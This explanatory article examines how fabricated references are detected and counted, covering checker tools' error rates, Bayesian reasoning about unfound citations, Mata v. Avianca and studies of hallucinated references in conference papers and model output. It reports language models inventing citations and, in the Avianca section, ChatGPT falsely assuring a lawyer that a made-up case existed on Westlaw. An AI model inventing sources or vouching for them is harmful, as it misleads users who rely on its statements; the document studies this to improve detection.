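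| A 1962 report by the obscure engineer's company | No DOI exists | Nothing similar | Undecided |
| An invented paper with a real paper's DOI | Leads to a different paper | Nothing similar | Probably fabricated |

The missing letter in "Baysian" is one change in 42 characters, so it hardly matters. A typing error in the author's name would matter much more. If the reference had the right title but gave the author as "Stevens", author similarity would be zero and the score would be 100 − 50 = 50, which is not above the threshold. The tool could then report that a real paper doesn't exist. For a paper with two authors, the same mistake would leave a score of 75.

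For the company report, CheckIfExist would find only records with unrelated titles and classify the report as nonexistent, as it would an invented one. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a checker that labels references such as unpublished manuscripts "unvalidatable" and reserves "suspicious" for those with contradictory details.

The third reference would pass a check that tested only whether the DOI works. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) call such a reference a hybrid fabrication. Their benchmark contains 2,526 real and fake references. On its main public set, a DOI-only check flagged 21.8% of the fakes.

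A DOI that leads to a different paper means the reference contains an error, but the cited work may still exist. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), when language models cite real works, they make the most errors in the DOI and the fewest in the title. Searching for the title is therefore a better way to check whether the work exists than following the DOI.

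Approximate matching can also go wrong, because some fabrications are altered versions of real papers. İlter found nine references that combined a real work's subject with invented authors and a changed title or venue. Two had the real work's correct identifier on arXiv, a preprint server. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. A checker that allows enough differences to accept every typing error will also accept some of these fabrications.

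Projects disagree about which faulty references count as fabricated. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but not those with only a wrong year or venue. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) also counts a reference if at least two key details, such as the venue and page numbers, match no reliable source. *CiteAnchor* (2026) separates faulty references that can be traced to a single real work from those that can't. Readers can still use the first kind once it is corrected.

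### A test of five tools

A checker needs testing on real references as well as fake ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a test that used only confirmed fabrications, and acknowledges that a tool that flagged every reference would have scored perfectly.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic, either because the title, authors, venue or DOI was wrong or because nobody could verify the reference. Of these 33, 26 came from one document.

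| Tool | Problematic references caught | Missed | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 28% |

RefChecker and CheckIfExist caught nearly all the problematic references but also flagged about half of the real ones. HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than problematic ones (75% against 73%), so its flags didn't help distinguish them in this test. This may be partly because its developer built it for papers in the format of one group of conferences.

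The other four tools flagged problematic references at about twice the rate of real ones. A flag from any of them would therefore roughly double the odds that a reference has a problem. These rates come from only three documents and could be quite different on other papers.

Badalova and Mayr attribute the mistakes to several causes but don't count how many came from each:

- **Extraction:** The tools often misread references in PDFs, and some were sensitive to the formatting of reference files.
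- **Incomplete metadata:** A tool can't confirm a field that is missing from the reference or the database. Records can also differ from a correct reference. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) found that its own checker flagged papers whose titles the citing authors had translated into English.
- **Coverage:** HalluCiteChecker searches only local copies of three databases, which concentrate on computing and related fields. Even tools with more databases can miss real works.
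- **Access:** Databases limit how many requests a program can send. As *Hallucination Detector* notes, a blocked request can produce the same zero score as a missing paper.

Using several databases helps only if the tool combines their results sensibly. Kim and colleagues let language models look up references, and the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43.1% of real references when it used a lookup tool and 12.7% when it judged from memory. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all the databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and sending the rest to a person.

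They also tested their own program, bibtex-updater, which left 14% of references undecided. The table shows its results under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of undecided references | Fakes flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Accept them as real | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Flag them as fake | 98.7% | 14.0% |

The difference between the last two rows shows that the program left about 17% of the fakes and 9% of the real references undecided. An undecided result therefore roughly doubles the odds that a reference is fake. If 2% of all references were fake, an undecided one would still have less than a 4% chance of being fake, so flagging it would usually be a mistake. These results may overstate the program's accuracy, because its developers built it alongside the benchmark and most of the fakes are artificial alterations of real references.

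### How often a missing reference is fabricated

Suppose a thorough existence check fails to find 98% of fabricated references and 5% of real ones. These figures are invented, though the second is close to the 4.9% that Zhao, Wang and colleagues could not match at first. The table applies them to 10,000 references from papers submitted to a journal, of which 1% are fabricated, and 10,000 from a chatbot, of which 20% are fabricated.

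| | Journal submissions | Chatbot output |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 100 | 2,000 |
| Fabricated and not found | 98 | 1,960 |
| Real and not found | 495 | 400 |
| Probability that a missing reference is fabricated | 17% | 83% |

By Bayes' rule, an empty search multiplies the odds of fabrication by 0.98/0.05, or about 20, for both the journal and the chatbot. But the odds before the search are 1 to 99 for the journal and 1 to 4 for the chatbot. Most of the journal's references that the search fails to find are real, because the journal has so many more real references than fabricated ones.

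The two starting rates are plausible. Russinovich and colleagues found that usually fewer than 1% of references in conference papers were fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that the rate has ranged from 18% to 95% in experiments with language models. Many of those experiments used older models, and a chatbot that searches before citing might fabricate far fewer than 20% of its references.

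Searching more thoroughly for real works would help the journal most. Zhao, Wang and colleagues missed only 1.54% of real works after cleaning their data. At that rate, a reference that the check couldn't find would have a 39% chance of being fabricated in the journal's case and a 94% chance in the chatbot's.

A journal should therefore investigate a missing reference rather than treat it as grounds for rejecting the paper. ICLR had at least three people review each paper with flagged references before rejecting any, and allowed appeals. ACL, a conference on language processing, also had experts confirm that flagged works did not exist. A chatbot's user can be stricter, because deleting every missing reference would be right about five times in six, and each mistake would remove only one source that was hard to find anyway.

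Kim and colleagues add that a low rate of false alarms matters most when reviewers have little time. If a published fabrication would be very harmful, or people will check every flag anyway, a tool that catches more fakes is better even if it raises more false alarms.

The starting rate also determines which scoring rule is most accurate. The next table is based on the same invented figures and on the assumption that the check never refutes a reference.

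| Treatment of missing references | Measured rate, journal | Measured rate, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as fabricated | 5.9% | 23.6% |
| Count each as half | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Exclude them | 0% | 0% |
| Actual rate | 1% | 20% |

Counting every missing reference as fabricated makes the journal's fabrication rate almost six times too high but gives nearly the right rate for the chatbot. Counting each one as half a fabrication overestimates the journal's rate and underestimates the chatbot's. Excluding missing references is useless in both cases, because they include almost all the fabricated ones.

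The assumption that a search fails to find 98% of fabrications may become less realistic. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers had cited but that the researchers could not link to any real publication. The last step of their own check accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so a fabrication that authors copy from one another could pass.

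### From "unable to locate" to proof

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court had to establish that cited decisions did not exist. On March 1, 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers replied that they had been "unable to locate" most of the cited cases, and listed seven. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion, the court also searched and could not find several of them.

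Steven Schwartz, who had written the passenger's filing, had also failed to find one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He later testified about his reasoning: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." In fact-checking terms, he assumed that coverage was low. He was partly right, because his firm's research service gave the firm limited access to federal cases. But the citation placed *Varghese* in the *Federal Reporter*, a published series that any large legal database should cover.

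In April, the court ordered the lawyers to file copies of nine decisions and warned that it would dismiss the lawsuit if they didn't. A search can fail because a citation contains a mistake, but a lawyer who has read a real decision should be able to produce it anyway. A lawyer's failure to produce a decision is therefore much stronger evidence that it doesn't exist than a failed search is. A journal editor could use the same test by asking an author for a copy of a source the editor can't find.

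The lawyers filed copies or excerpts of eight decisions and admitted they could not find the ninth. The copies contained further details that the court could check. The table shows what the court found about *Varghese*, supposedly a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Most of these findings appear in Castel's order of May 4, 2023.

| Detail | Result of the check |
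|---|---|
| A party named Varghese | The court's clerk confirmed that it had had no such party since 2010, when its electronic filing system began |
| Docket number 18-13694 | Belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Volume 925, page 1339 of the *Federal Reporter* | Falls within a decision by a different appeals court |
| Legal databases | Neither Westlaw nor Lexis has the case |
| Decisions that *Varghese* cites | Several do not exist, and other cases appear at the pages given |

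The clerk had no record of the party. Because the register is complete for the relevant years, closed-world reasoning lets us treat that absence as evidence that the case does not exist. The docket number provides a different kind of evidence. It identifies one case, so finding another case under it directly contradicts the citation. A typing error could explain a wrong docket number or page, but not why the clerk had no record of the party.

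The ninth case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shows why checking the title is not enough. The Supreme Court decided a case with that name in 1996, so a title search would have found it. But the citation was to a 2008 appeals court decision about bankruptcy, and the real case did not discuss bankruptcy. Castel concluded that the case "does not exist as cited".

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, applies a similarly strict standard to academic references. It calls a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find it and it contains verifiably fabricated details.

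The passenger's lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions they had filed. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

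## Counting fabricated references in published papers

Researchers who look for fabricated references in published papers usually start with a program that produces a long list of references it could not find. People then search for each one by hand, and most turn out to be real. Two studies from 2026 give enough detail to show how far a raw "not found" count overstates fabrication.

### ACL conference papers

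In *HalluCitation Matters* (January 2026), Yusuke Sakai, Hidetaka Kamigaito and Taro Watanabe examined papers from three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Their program checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences. It flagged a reference if no title in four databases was at least 90% similar.

| Step | Papers | References |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 and 2025 | 17,842 | 741,656 |
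| Flagged because no title matched | 2,950 | 4,104 |
| Confirmed by hand | 295 | 295 to 822 |

A flagged reference counted as fabricated if a manual search found no such work, or only a similar one that differed in at least two key details.

The researchers moved on to the next paper as soon as they had confirmed one fabrication, so they have no total for fabricated references. But their figures imply that the 295 papers contained 822 flagged references, and at least one in each paper was a fabrication. Between 7% and 20% of the flagged references were therefore fabrications, and the raw count was 5 to 14 times too high.

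Papers with several flagged references were much more likely to contain a fabrication than papers with one. The manual search confirmed a fabrication in 5.5% of papers with a single flag. If each flag independently had a 5.5% chance of being right, about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a fabrication, but 61% did. False flags caused by database gaps and misread PDFs tend to be isolated, whereas an author who pastes in one made-up reference has often pasted in others.

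The number of papers with confirmed fabricated references rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%), a ninefold increase in the rate. The share of papers with a reference flagged by the program rose by only about a quarter, from 14.3% to 18.1%, so the program's output alone would have understated the increase.

### Computing education papers

For *Testing Our Foundations* (September 2026), Paul Denny and seven colleagues obtained the records of the ACM Digital Library, which holds the publications of a large computing society. They used a program to check 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021 against those records. The program failed to link 73,968 of them to a record, though many of these presumably cite works from other publishers. The researchers so focused on references that appeared to cite computing education venues, where a missing record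 is more suspicious.

| Step | References left |
|---|---|
| No link to a record in the library | 73,968 |
| Appears to cite a computing education venue | 904 |
| No title match in Semantic Scholar either | 239 |
| No valid record after manual searches, and verifiably false details | 13 to 30 |

The last row is a range because the researchers also searched by hand for 225 references that the program had linked to a real paper but that listed the wrong authors. They found that 30 of the combined 464 candidates were fabricated, in 14 papers. Thirteen were completely invented and presumably came from the other 239 candidates, since the 225 had matched real papers. The remaining 17 combined a real title with false details and could have come from either group.

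Therefore, at most 13% of the 239 references and at most 3.3% of the 904 were fabricated. Counting all 239 as fabricated would overstate the number of fabrications at least eightfold, and counting all 904 would overstate it at least thirtyfold.

Author errors were also weak evidence of fabrication. Most of the 225 references with author errors were just missing one or more names. In another 229 cases, the published PDF was correct and the library's own data was wrong. For example, its record of one paper gave the name Chesñevar as "Ches nevar".

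All 30 fabrications appeared in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest conference in the data, the number rose from 3 to 17. These totals are small enough that one paper can change them greatly, and a single paper at another conference contained seven of the 30.

### Why the totals are too low

Both studies are designed to avoid accusing authors wrongly, even though this means missing some fabrications. A missed fabrication only makes the total too low, whereas a wrong accusation can seriously harm an author, because conferences reject papers over fabricated references and *HalluCitation Matters* lists the affected papers.

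Many of the fabricated references these studies missed were probably among those they did not check. Denny and colleagues did not search for the roughly 73,000 unlinked references to other venues, which make up 64% of their data. Sakai and colleagues skipped references that mentioned neither arXiv nor an ACL conference. Fabricated entries in Google Scholar, such as one for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" supposedly from ACL 2024, can also mislead a manual search.

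In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million references from AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their program searched Google Scholar and the wider web before flagging a reference as missing, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites or other non-academic sources, 136 had seriously wrong details, and 603 (24%) were untraceable. So people could trace most of the references that even a thorough automatic search had missed.

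To estimate how many bad references the program had accepted, Xu and colleagues checked 400 accepted references and found no bad ones. The error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 bad references among 2.2 million, many times the 739 they confirmed.

Not all untraceable references come from language models. One security paper published in 2022, before most researchers had access to a chatbot, cites a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr" that isn't in the conference's proceedings. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

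Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate the number of fabricated references without identifying them individually. They measure the share of references that their search can't match, then subtract the share it couldn't match before chatbots were common. By August 2025 the difference was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across four collections.

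This method treats an undecided reference as neither real nor fabricated, which suits a search with imperfect coverage. It assumes that the rate of ordinary failures hasn't changed. If authors began citing more works that databases lack, such as company reports, the excess would include real works. The researchers still consider their total a lower bound, because their search checks only titles and accepts small differences.

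### Rates per paper and per reference

The 2.59% from the ACL conferences in 2025 is a share of papers, while the 0.39% from arXiv is a share of references, so the two can't be compared directly. ACL papers have about 42 references each. If 0.39% of references were fabricated and these were scattered at random, about 15% of such papers would contain at least one. If the fabrications were all in papers whose references were entirely fabricated, only 0.39% of papers would be affected.

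The true pattern lies between these extremes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that most affected papers have a few unmatched references among many good ones, which suggests that the arXiv rate corresponds to more than 2.59% of papers. A direct comparison would need the number of fabricated references in each paper, which Sakai and colleagues don't have because they stopped at the first one they found in each paper.

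Confirmed fabrications make up between 0.04% and 0.11% of all references in the ACL papers. That is well below the arXiv figure, but it covers two years instead of one month and includes only fabrications that people confirmed by hand.

### NeurIPS and ICLR

The most widely reported counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for checking references. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large AI conference. They list 100 references that a person confirmed were fabricated. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another; either figure is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

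The rate for submissions to ICLR 2026 was much higher. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers and found at least one fabricated reference in 50 of them, or 17%. These papers had not yet been accepted, so the conferences' selection of papers may explain some of the difference.

The 17% probably doesn't hold for all of ICLR's submissions. If it did, about 3,250 of the 19,525 submissions would have contained a fabricated reference. But according to ICLR, its organisers rejected only 779 papers for rule violations of any kind, including every paper in which they had confirmed fabricated references. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, which might account for some of the gap. The organisers may also have applied a stricter standard than GPTZero, or missed cases.

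In a statement to Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*), the NeurIPS board argued that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Sakai and colleagues also oppose automatic penalties, partly because authors can copy a false entry from a database without using AI. They recommend asking authors for corrections when a paper contains only a few such references.

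### Garbled and invented references

A reference with a real title and invented authors counts as a fabrication in the computing education study and in GPTZero's lists. Under the rule Sakai and colleagues used, it counts only if a second key detail, such as the venue, is also wrong. The programs in *GhostCite* and in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' study compare only titles, so they would accept it. The choice of rule can change a total considerably. Of the 30 fabrications in computing education papers, 17 had real titles, so comparing only titles would probably have missed more than half of them.

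GPTZero's distinction between fabricated and flawed references is not entirely clear. Under its definition, dropped authors are a sign that a language model wrote the reference, while misspellings, dead links and other errors that a person might make don't count. But one of its examples of a merely "flawed" reference is missing an author.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references from NeurIPS papers. Sixty-six appeared to be complete inventions, 27 mixed real and false details, four had an identifier that led to a different paper, and three fell into other categories. The proportions are approximate because Ansari classified the references alone and relied on GPTZero's notes.

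A reference that looks invented may have begun as a real one. GPTZero listed a reference to "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation" and noted that neither the author nor the title matched anything. The researchers who cited it replied that they had made a mistake in generating the reference and had meant to cite "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author. Whether a reference was garbled or invented matters little to a reader trying to find the source. It matters more when judging the researchers who cited it, because someone who garbled a reference may have read the real paper.

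### Fabrication in direct model output

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models fabricate references on request. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. The models could not search the web. The researchers then looked for each title the models gave in four indexes and checked near matches by hand.

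| Result | All 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| No such title in any index | 55.4% |
| Real title and a correct identifier | 30.9% |
| Real title but no correct identifier | 12.0% |
| Model declined to answer | 1.7% |

Of the responses from the five models released in 2026, 35.3% had no matching title. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the problem persists when models have web search.

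Refusals affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time. Among the responses that gave a reference, its rate was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and had a rate of 13.0%, so it was more reliable when it answered.

The fabrication rate also depends on how garbled references are classified. Among references with a real title and a correct identifier, only about half had the right authors. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Counting references with wrong author lists as fabrications would raise the overall rate from 55% to about 70%.

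### Whether obscure topics fare worse

Topaz and colleagues chose passages from ten medical fields but don't compare the fields. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) does compare fields, using 69,557 references from ten models. The share of references that Naser's program could not confirm in three databases was lowest for language processing and AI (26.6%) and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), with biomedicine and climate science at about 40%.

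Databases could be less complete for structural engineering, but they would have to be much less complete to explain the whole gap. If the models were equally reliable in both fields and the databases contained every real paper on language processing, the databases would have to contain only 68% of those on structural engineering. That seems unlikely, because the real papers the models cited were mostly famous, with medians of several hundred citations or more, and databases seldom lack such papers.

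The larger problem is that Naser's program also rejected many garbled references to real papers. It scored each reference out of 100 for similarity to the closest record and confirmed only those that scored at least 80. A language model with web search rechecked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and classified 71 of them as real. Accepting everything above 65 would reduce the overall rate from 42% to 17%. Naser gives the rates by field only for the stricter threshold, so wrong details in references to real engineering papers may explain some of the gap.

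Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that coverage is not the whole explanation. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The average share of invalid references ranged from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. The researchers then searched by hand for 400 of the invalid references and found that only eight were real works or had otherwise been wrongly rejected.

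At that error rate, the program would have wrongly rejected about 3,300 references in total. Even if all of them had been about digital libraries, the rate for that area would still be around 40%. However, obscurity may not explain the high rate. Artificial intelligence is not an obscure subject, yet one model failed on every reference about it because it had combined pieces of the example papers in its prompt. Differences between prompts may therefore account for some of the differences between areas.

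Comparing topics within one discipline reduces the coverage problem, since the same databases and journals cover all of them. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that Niimi (2025) also found that models reproduce a reference more accurately the more often other papers have cited it.

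Database coverage could have had a much larger effect on another result that Naser describes. Mugaanyi and colleagues found fabrication rates above 80% when prompts mentioned lower-income countries, but they checked the references only against Crossref. As Abbonato notes, Crossref may lack regional journals, where much of the research on those countries is likely to appear.

Models therefore probably fabricate more references on obscure topics, but these studies can't show how much of the measured difference is real. Xu and colleagues' program found a close title match for 99.6% of the references they checked from published AI and security papers, so its coverage of those fields is nearly complete. Running the same test on real references about structural engineering or Kenyan public health would show how much to correct the rates for those subjects.
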